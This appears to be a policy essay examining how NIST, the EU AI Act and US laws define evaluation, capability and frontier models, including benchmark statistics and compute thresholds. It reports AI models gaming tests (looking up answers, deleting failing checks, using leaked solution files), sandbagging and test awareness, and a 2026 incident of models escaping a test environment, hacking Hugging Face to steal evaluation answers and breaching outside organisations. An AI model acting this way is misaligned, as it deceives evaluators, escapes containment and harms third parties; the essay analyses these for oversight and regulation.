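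The pilot also provides some evidence of how far a measured capability depends on the test procedure. NIST tested each application in three ways. In "model testing", which is meant to evaluate capabilities, testers used a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break the application's rules. This is a narrower meaning than in NIST's other AI texts, where programs can also do the red teaming. In field testing, people used the application roughly as they would at home. The fixed prompts for the meal planner were eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a vegetarian, a coeliac, a party of eight and a budget of $50.

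NIST scored each application from 0 to 10 for risks to validity and reliability, with higher scores for greater risk. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in the field. A travel planner scored 0.72 on its five fixed prompts, 2.88 in red teaming and 2.36 in the field. The meal planner therefore looked much riskier on the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, while the travel planner looked safer. The pilot used too few prompts to show which result is nearer the truth. But the fixed-prompt ("capability") scores alone would have given a reader a poor idea of what happened when people used these applications.

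The same glossary gives "validity" an unusual meaning. It quotes the ISO 9000 definition of validation under that heading, then defines validity in the pilot as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. NIST's TEVV outline, published a few months earlier, treats validity as a property of the evaluation method. "The evaluation found high validity" could therefore mean that the test was good or that the application's output met its requirements.

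The third meaning is statistical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) treats capability as a hidden quantity that an evaluator can estimate from a model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

| Text | Evaluation or testing | Capability | What "validity" describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's TEVV outline | Evaluation judges something against documented criteria, and testing is one repeatable way to do it | Not among the planned entries | The method |
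| NIST's AI 800-1 | No entry | No entry, but "performance" means capability and adaptability | No entry |
| NIST's AI 700-2 | Fixed prompts, red teaming or field use | What testers expect an application to do | The application's output |
| AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues | Scoring answers to a benchmark | A hidden quantity estimated from the answers | The statistics |
| The network's guide | A set of tasks for a model | No entry, but a "measurement construct" is an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly | The evaluation |
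| EU AI Act and code of practice | No definition in the Act, several methods in the code | The Act defines only "high-impact capabilities", a legal category | The evaluation |

### One score, two accuracies

The developer's 80% can be an answer to two different questions, which Keller and colleagues separate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions from which those might have come. If p₁ is the chance that the model answers the first question correctly, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to question n, then:

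Benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Generalized accuracy is the average of the same chances over the whole wider set, most of which the model never sees.

If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, each p is either 1 or 0, and running the test again would produce the same 160 correct answers. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with no uncertainty.

Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different 200 questions. The summary of AI 800-3, NIST's *New Report*, gives the usual rule for the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 80% of the answers right, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and the standard error is 0.4 / √200, or about 0.028. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 percentage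 points, on each side, so it runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

The distinction matters most when people rank models. Suppose an equally consistent rival gets 150 of the same 200 questions right, so the first chatbot is better by exactly five points on this benchmark. If only the first is right on 25 questions and only the rival is right on 15, a 95% interval for the difference on the wider set runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the rival might be just as good or slightly better. NIST notes that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

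Most chatbots can give different answers to the same question. One with an 80% chance of answering each benchmark question correctly would also score about 80%, but a single run leaves some doubt even about its benchmark accuracy, because the score might be high or low by chance. Asking each question ten times would narrow the interval from 5.5 points either side to about 1.8. For a chatbot that always repeats its answers, the extra tries would add no information.

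Keller and colleagues tested these ideas on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They found that the usual rule gives intervals that are too wide if the evaluator only wants benchmark accuracy. If the evaluator wants generalized accuracy, the rule is valid but inefficient. More tries per question can narrow the interval, and a generalized linear mixed model can narrow it further but requires extra assumptions.

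In its simplest form, the technique gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the chance p of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If ability and difficulty are equal, p, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. If ability is greater by 2, p is about 88%. An evaluator estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of answers, much as exam boards do when pupils sit different papers. This ability is what AI 800-3 means by "capability".

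The fitted model can also show differences that an average hides. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the models averaged roughly 83%. On the first task, word problems about small tables of data, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent when given the same question again. On the second, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, more of the variation came from models getting the same question right on one try and wrong on the next.

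All of this depends on the wider set of similar questions, which hardly anyone has written down. The usual interval treats the benchmark as a random sample of that set, but in practice authors pick questions because they are hard, easy to grade or typical of an exam. A statistician can calculate the interval without knowing what population it describes, so a developer who reports "74.5% to 85.5% on science questions" should be prepared to explain which science questions that range covers.

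### From accuracy to capability

Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy only describes how well a system answers questions. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the blog of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives mathematics as an example. People claim that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark only measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. The score would be the same whether the system got the answers by reasoning, recalling similar problems or eliminating implausible options.

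More data doesn't solve this. The developer would need about 6,150 questions to narrow the chatbot's interval to one point either side, and if those questions measured the wrong thing, the added precision wouldn't help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and which passes every check of internal consistency. Its creators had copied the questions from a popular tutorial site, and the top-ranked models are those that had the site in their training data.

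AI 800-3 contains an example of a test that didn't measure quite what its labels suggest. Question writers labelled each GPQA-Diamond question by the level of expertise it suited, such as a strong undergraduate or an expert. Those labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models, and the typical difficulty was nearly the same in all three groups that NIST plotted. Different things may be difficult for humans and models, or the labels may have been wrong even for humans. NIST leaves both possibilities open. Either way, answering an "expert" question doesn't necessarily require more capability from a model than answering an undergraduate one.

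One could define the capability by the procedure used to measure it. "Scientific reasoning" would then mean the score on these 200 questions, just as a clinic may define a fever as a reading above 38°C. This is a legitimate operational definition, but it makes the claim that the benchmark measures scientific reasoning automatically true, which removes most of the claim's interest. Doctors care about 38°C because they have evidence that such readings go with illness, and without that evidence they would know only what the thermometer read. A second benchmark for scientific reasoning would also, by definition, measure a different capability, so nobody could ask which was the better test.

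The network wants evaluators to write a precise operational definition of what they are measuring, then explain why the tasks are relevant to it, compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar abilities, and discuss where it falls short. The guide isn't quite consistent about what a construct is. Its glossary describes an abstract concept "not directly measurable", such as mathematical reasoning, while its main text gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That ability is close to a criterion in Salaudeen and colleagues' sense, and is much easier to test. An evaluator could meet the guide's requirements with little work by choosing constructs of that sort, which would be a good outcome if the published claims were equally modest.

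Testers can also draw conclusions about dangerous abilities without a general definition of capability. NIST's AI 800-1 sorts tests by how they relate to the harmful task of concern. Some match the task closely, some are safe substitutes for it, some cover a single step, some only require similar skills, and some are much easier. The much easier tests are useful when a model fails them. A model that can't answer simple questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide someone through making a weapon, even if experts disagree about what exactly the questions measure. But a model that answers them all might still be useless in a laboratory. Leading models have improved and few now fail the easy tests, so these tests offer less and less reassurance about the models that matter most.

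### How hard did the testers try?

The result of a capability test depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's ability. The network defines capability elicitation as experiments "designed to unlock or enhance a model's ability after it has been trained". Unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. Rewording a confusing question may uncover an ability the model already had, while training the model on another thousand chemistry problems may give it a new one. In the second case, the score reflects both the original model and the extra training.

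Which of these to measure depends on the purpose of the test. A determined criminal could retrain a model whose weights are available for download, so a misuse test should allow for that. A school buying a homework helper doesn't need to consider it. NIST's draft AI 800-2 calls the same activity "performance optimization", which has the advantage of not implying that the model already had a hidden ability.

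The effort put into a test can considerably change a model's score. The network refers evaluators to a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models succeeded at more cybersecurity tasks when they had larger budgets for each attempt. A capability score is therefore incomplete without the budget used. Low scores are a particular problem because a tester can show that a certain amount of effort produced no success, but can't show that more effort or a cleverer prompt would have failed as well. The EU code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability, though meeting that requirement doesn't establish how close testers came to the model's limit.

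Elicitation also needs its own questions, separate from those used for the final score. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a benchmark, they may have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the benchmark. Testers would look at a handful of questions by hand, use 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

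That could leave the developer with 50 of the 200 questions. If the chatbot gets 40 of them right, it still scores 80%, but the interval for its generalized accuracy now runs from about 69% to 91%, twice as wide as before. The careful developer therefore gets a less precise result than the careless one, and may look worse for it. The network accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. The developer could write many more questions, but that is expensive if each needs an expert.

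### Best case or every time?

The two chatbots in the earlier example both score 80%. The first always gets the same 160 questions right, while the second has an independent 80% chance of being right each time it tries a question. If each has five tries at every question, the result depends on how the testers count those tries.

| Rule for scoring five tries | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
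| Average of all tries | 80% | 80% |
| At least one try is right | 80% | 99.97% |
| All five tries are right | 80% | 33% |

More data will not settle which chatbot is more capable, because the relevant rule depends on the use. Someone planning an attack who can check whether an answer works will be willing to try five times, so the second row is the relevant one for misuse. A pharmacy that wants to automate dosage checks should look at the third row. All three rules are well-defined procedures, and each meets NIST's description of a test. Attack success rates have the same problem.

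NIST's guidance on benchmark testing is mostly about capability. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft of AI 800-2 covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and ends with a glossary. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and asked, among other things, which further terms it should define. The network still cited it as an initial public draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

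Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft leaves out reliability as a goal of evaluation. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The AI 800-2 glossary defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, but a benchmark score from a single run does not show whether a system would succeed if run again.

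The Princeton researchers propose measuring four things besides accuracy: whether a system does the same thing each time, whether it handles reworded instructions and technical faults, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five tries at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and developers have since replaced those models with much better ones.

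Their study also matters to anyone adding reliability to a standard, because a benchmark error that lowers accuracy by only a point or two can do more harm to a measure of how well a system predicts its own failures. In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of the official answers were wrong, so a system that was confident and correct lost marks and appeared overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks whose answers they had checked, scores for predicting failure improved for nearly every system.

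Consistency matters even for a system that rarely fails. Suppose the pharmacy's dosage check has five steps that must all go right, and a model has a 97% chance of success on each, independently of the others. It would complete the whole check only 86% of the time. A benchmark that scored single steps would show 97%, even though about one check in seven would go wrong.

The Princeton criticism of NIST is partly fair. The draft mentions robustness and discusses how many times to run each question, though mainly as a way to balance cost against uncertainty. NIST has also said that it expects to write guidance on other kinds of evaluation. Still, repeated runs cost little compared with most of what the draft recommends, and an evaluator who has already run each question five times could report consistency at almost no extra cost, so it is hard to see why guidance on reliability should wait for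 another document.

### Models that suspect a test

The network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being evaluated. Evaluators can sometimes see this in the model's written reasoning, and the network advises them to report it. A model may also respond to the possibility of being evaluated without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

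A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. Testers could check this by comparing its behaviour in runs where it mentions a possible test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. But if it mentioned a test in 950 of 1,000 runs, only 50 would be left for comparison, and those might involve unusual scenarios.

The main concern in a capability evaluation is that a model might deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if elicitation was poor, and it would be even weaker evidence if the model was sandbagging.

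High scores are usually easier to interpret, since a model can't easily solve a hard problem by pretending. But the network lists exceptions in which models looked up a benchmark's answers online, deleted the checks that their programs were failing, or found a file of solutions that someone had left in the test environment. A scoring program counts each of these as a success. They demonstrate a capability, perhaps one that would alarm a security team, but not the one the benchmark is meant to measure. The network advises testers to cut off internet access where they can and to read the transcripts, because they can't detect these cases from the score alone.

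### Does it help to name the construct?

NIST could reply that its own documents already make most of these points. The announcement of AI 800-2 states that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of evaluation. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators name the construct they want to measure, state whether the benchmark is only a proxy for it, and qualify their claims accordingly. The TEVV outline lists many limitations, including that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria and that results go out of date. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) points out that AI 200-2 invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

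This is a strong reply to the charge that NIST confuses scores with capabilities. It also suggests that the lack of a definition of capability matters less than it first appears. If every evaluator states which ability a test is meant to measure, a general definition adds little, and a bad one such as "expected functionality" could do harm. The network's guide takes much the same approach.

Showing that a test measures a construct is harder than naming the construct. A developer can write "construct: scientific reasoning" at the top of a report and change nothing else. Evaluators also need evidence that the test measures scientific reasoning, and NIST can't offer them much of a method for gathering that evidence. Keller, Steed and Bergman's blog post lists open questions in AI measurement, including how to develop construct validity, how to tell best-case performance from average reliability,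 and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

A developer that followed all this advice could truthfully announce that its chatbot answered 160 of 200 questions correctly on one try, with stated settings. It could add that the chatbot would probably score between 74.5% and 85.5% on similar questions, and that nobody has checked whether the result carries over to laboratory work. The guidance is voluntary, and nothing in it stops the developer from announcing that the chatbot can reason about science.

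## Which models count as frontier or systemic-risk models?

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The maker of one of the most capable models also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Applying these extra duties requires deciding which models are the most capable. People in the industry call them frontier models, but neither NIST's draft on misuse, nor ISO/IEC 22989 and its draft amendment, nor the AI Act defines that term. Each of the newer texts defines a related category instead. The ISO/IEC category depends on how many tasks a model can serve, NIST's also depends on size and danger, and the EU's top category depends on how a model compares with competing models.

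### Foundation models, with and without danger

ISO/IEC's draft amendment *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a "wide range of tasks in one or more domains". A note adds that developers typically train such models on a large amount of data, but this isn't a condition. The definition has no minimum size or compute threshold and doesn't mention risk. The words "in one or more domains" broaden it further, so a weather model that engineers can readily adapt to storm tracks, floods, air quality and crop yields could qualify even if it doesn't generate text.

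NIST uses "foundation model" for a much smaller class. AI 800-1, its draft guidelines on misuse, has a single glossary entry for "Dual-Use Foundation Model or Foundation Model" and uses the shorter name elsewhere. The entry applies to "these guidelines only". Without that limit, NIST's advice for makers of large and dangerous models would seem to apply to the weather model.

NIST took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, which means it learns from unlabelled material, for example by predicting the next word. It has at least "tens of billions of parameters", the numbers adjusted during training, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or could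 easily be modified to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

The size condition excludes some dangerous models. A model with eight billion parameters falls outside the definition even if it can provide detailed information about nerve agents, and it is arguable whether one with twelve billion qualifies. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but leaves those to other guidance.

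The danger condition is harder to apply because it requires a capability evaluation, which is uncertain. The phrase "easily modified" adds more uncertainty because the order doesn't define how easy the modification must be. An afternoon of extra training for a few hundred dollars presumably counts as easy, unlike a six-month project by specialists, but developers have to guess about cases in between.

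Safeguards don't affect whether a model qualifies. If a chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses every such request, it is still a dual-use foundation model. NIST's draft gives a good reason for this. It describes safeguards as often brittle, since models trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. So red-teaming that shows only that the refusals held doesn't exclude a model from the category.

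The order set the conditions for reporting to the government separately from this definition. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold could cover a model useful only for proteins, which probably isn't "applicable across a wide range of contexts". A developer that trained a dangerous general model with 10^25 operations would not have had to report it under the interim rule. These duties ended when the order was revoked.

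### General-purpose models in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition includes models trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data but is not limited to them, and it does not depend on how dangerous a model is.

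A company can't easily tell from this wording whether its model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an "indicative criterion" rather than a list of tasks, which they reject as unworkable. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

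The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission explains that the examples behind the lower figure included models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Officials first decided which models they wanted in the category, then raised the number to fit. That is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but it means that 10^23 isn't based on research showing that models become general at that point.

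The annex to the guidelines shows how rough the compute threshold is. One recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) associates generality with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the training compute typical of such a model. The annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, even though it has only 600 million parameters, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

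The range of tasks a model can do can override the criterion in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do many kinds of task. The European Commission also gives examples of models for chess, music and weather. Its weather model falls outside the EU category because it can't generate text, speech or images and performs only a narrow set of tasks, though a sufficiently adaptable weather model could still be a foundation model under the ISO/IEC definition.

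### Systemic risk and the most advanced models

In the EU, the main way a general-purpose model qualifies as a systemic-risk model is by having high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and be able to spread at scale. The Commission's examples, as Fortune (2026) reported them, include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

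Whether a risk counts as systemic therefore depends partly on how a model compares with others. Suppose the leading models score about 90 on a biology test in 2026 and about 97 in 2028. A model that still scores 90 in 2028 no longer matches the most advanced. If it could help someone grow a dangerous virus in 2026, it still can, but the risk may no longer be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and so may no longer meet the definition of systemic. The European Commission expects the level of capability required to change as capabilities increase, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level".

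The case for a class that moves with the leading models is that regulators have limited staff and nobody has experience with the newest models. Defenders have had a chance to prepare for what a two-year-old model can do, and a fixed capability threshold would eventually cover nearly every new model. The drawback is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. If a hundred models could help with a biological weapon, a moving class could leave out the ninety that trail the leaders, even though being behind doesn't make them safer. The dual-use definition applies regardless of how many other models have the same capabilities.

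The comparison is also vague. On a strict reading, only the best model in the world matches or exceeds the most advanced one. The Commission reads the phrase more loosely, to mean "amongst" the most advanced, but does not say how many models that includes. It is unclear whether a model that leads in programming but lags in chemistry would count.

Legislators added the presumption in Article 51(2) for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to make the class easier to identify. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and is supposed to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page that shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment. The page also links to the July 2025 guidelines, which the Commission has promised to review as technology and markets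 change.

The Act therefore has a definition that moves by itself and a number that stays put until officials move it. As training runs grow, more models will pass 10^25 FLOP while remaining well behind the leaders. (Whether compute is a good guide to capability in the first place is a separate dispute.) The European Commission describes what happens to a company in that position:

- It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Since companies allocate compute in advance, that can be before the main training run begins.
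- It may argue, with the notification, that its model isn't among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the company, which should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them.
- Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, they end on the day it informs the company.

A company can't avoid having its model classified by promising safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. The EU and US texts agree on this point, although the EU classifies models by how they rank against other models and the US by how dangerous they are.

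The procedure fits poorly with a definition that shifts as models improve. Providers submit arguments against the presumption with their notification, and the Commission judges them by which models are the most advanced at that time. The guidelines set out no similar procedure for a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind, even though it may no longer meet the definition.

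The other problem arises when a developer matches the most capable models with unusually little compute. Under Article 51, its model belongs in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has the capabilities, whatever the FLOP count. But under the guidelines, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify for now. The developer could therefore have the other duties of a systemic-risk provider without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

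The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission could therefore designate a model that is popular but no longer among the best. The maker of a model designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines describe no such option for a company that notified the Commission, as the Act requires, after passing the compute threshold.

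### Laws and orders that define "frontier"

American lawmakers have been more willing to define "frontier". The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same compute threshold but also required the training to have cost more than $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law.

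These definitions are easier to apply than the EU's, but they stray from the usual meaning of "frontier", which shifts as models improve. California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold for training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations will still be a "frontier model" in ten years, even if it is obsolete by then, unless legislators change the figure. The AI Act keeps the idea of a moving frontier without using the word.

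The federal government has since defined a frontier model without specifying an amount of compute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out its use to create a mandatory licence.

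This is an operational definition, but because the tests are secret, outsiders can't apply it or judge how well the benchmarks measure hacking ability. It is also narrow, because a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but bad at breaking into computers wouldn't qualify. Under the 2023 order, such a model would clearly have counted as dangerous. NIST's director is consulted but doesn't set the threshold. The order doesn't define "frontier models" when it uses the term without "covered", in the passage on licensing.

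### Two models under every definition

Two hypothetical models show how far these categories differ. Both are general-purpose chatbots on sale in the EU, built in the usual way as dense transformers, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For such models, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the rough number of operations per parameter per token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

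The smaller model has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

| Text and category | What decides | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft ISO/IEC amendment, "foundation model" | Range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
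| Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 800-1, "dual-use foundation model" | Breadth, size and dangerous performance | Large enough, but depends on tests | Large enough, but depends on tests |
| Executive Order 14110, interim reporting rule (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations | No | No |
| EU AI Act, "general-purpose AI model" | Generality, with 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | Matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Not presumed, but possible through capabilities or designation | Presumed, but the company can contest it |
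| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, "frontier model" | More than 10^26 operations | No | No |
| 2026 executive order, "covered frontier model" | Classified cyber benchmarks | Outsiders can't tell | Outsiders can't tell |

The larger model is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but isn't a frontier model under California law. To become one, it would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The smaller model is closer to a threshold, since training it on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring it under the EU presumption, even if the extra data did little to improve its abilities.

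The Commission allows compute estimates an error of 30% either way, which would put the smaller model between about 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and leave both classifications unchanged. What a developer includes in the total can matter more. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count evaluations, red-teaming or failed experiments. It also leaves out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one, even if the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train.

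Two rows of the table remain open because filling them would require more than compute figures: someone would have to test the models for dangerous abilities and decide what score is high enough. For the dual-use definition, the order names no test or score. A test and a score may exist for the 2026 order, but only officials and the developers they choose to inform would know whether a model qualifies.

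### Models still in the laboratory

The example also assumed that both models were already on the market. That matters in the EU because Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Article 2(8) also excludes them. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge.

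Systemic-risk models are a subclass of general-purpose models, so a model that doesn't count as general-purpose can't count as a systemic-risk model. On a literal reading, the larger chatbot therefore isn't a systemic-risk model until the day it goes on sale, however dangerous it is when its training ends.

The exception lets universities experiment without a compliance department and spares companies from documenting every prototype. It also fits a law that regulates products. According to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release. But a model can do harm before anyone buys it, and the American texts include measures that apply before then. Executive Order 14110 required reports on planned training, SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their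 internal use of frontier models, and the 2026 order invites developers to submit models under development.

In the summer of 2026, models from two companies broke into outside systems during testing. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models, including one called Sol, escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking. An Anthropic model also reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

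Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the companies, but said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models in the world. Her officials wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape.

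*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales.

Cyber offence and loss of control are both on the Commission's list of systemic risks, so the incidents are the kind the systemic-risk category was written to cover. It is less clear whether the models were in that category at the time. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The plain wording of Article 3(63) supports them, and it takes precedence over any guidelines. Bloomberg's sources, as Stanciuc relays them, suggest the Commission might respond by treating the incidents as a failure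 to assess risk during internal research.

The guidelines give that response some support. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until people stop using it, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. On this view, a company that sells a model must answer for how it handled that model before the sale. The early notification rule also supports the response. If the exception removed all duties until a model reached the market, it would be odd for the Act to require companies to notify the Commission during training, or even before it.

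But this argument works only for a model that the company eventually sells or firmly plans to sell. If the company abandons a model after it escapes, the model never goes on the market, and the literal reading is hard to rebut. An exception for models "before" they reach the market also doesn't cover a model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped from a test. The company might say that it was testing a new version, but the guidelines make that defence difficult because they count the provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life.

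Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act regulates. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies' models reached the internet, but neither company intended this, so the wording suggests that the definition does not cover these incidents. That would be a strange result, because the Act would cover a planned trial outside the laboratory but not an accidental one.

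Timing may give the companies another defence. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August. The guidelines say the duties had applied since August 2025, and that the Commission would enforce them against any provider not fully compliant when its powers began. Officials might therefore find it easier to pursue a failure that continued into August, such as weak containment or an uncorrected poor risk assessment, than the July break-in itself.

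The Commission hasn't published its legal reasoning, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the exception covers. For OpenAI, much could depend on whether European customers were already using the Sol model that escaped.

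## Is training compute a sound way to pick out the models that matter?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. Training compute is a reasonable guide to who is building the largest models of the day, but a poor one to which models are dangerous. It is getting worse at identifying dangerous models because developers need less compute every year to reach the same abilities.

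### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the first full case for using compute. One of their main arguments is that a company can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model whose capabilities could be tested. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the company has to plan it, and can estimate the total compute from the model's design and the amount of data.

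Training compute is also simple to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or fewer chips running for longer. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model or its data.

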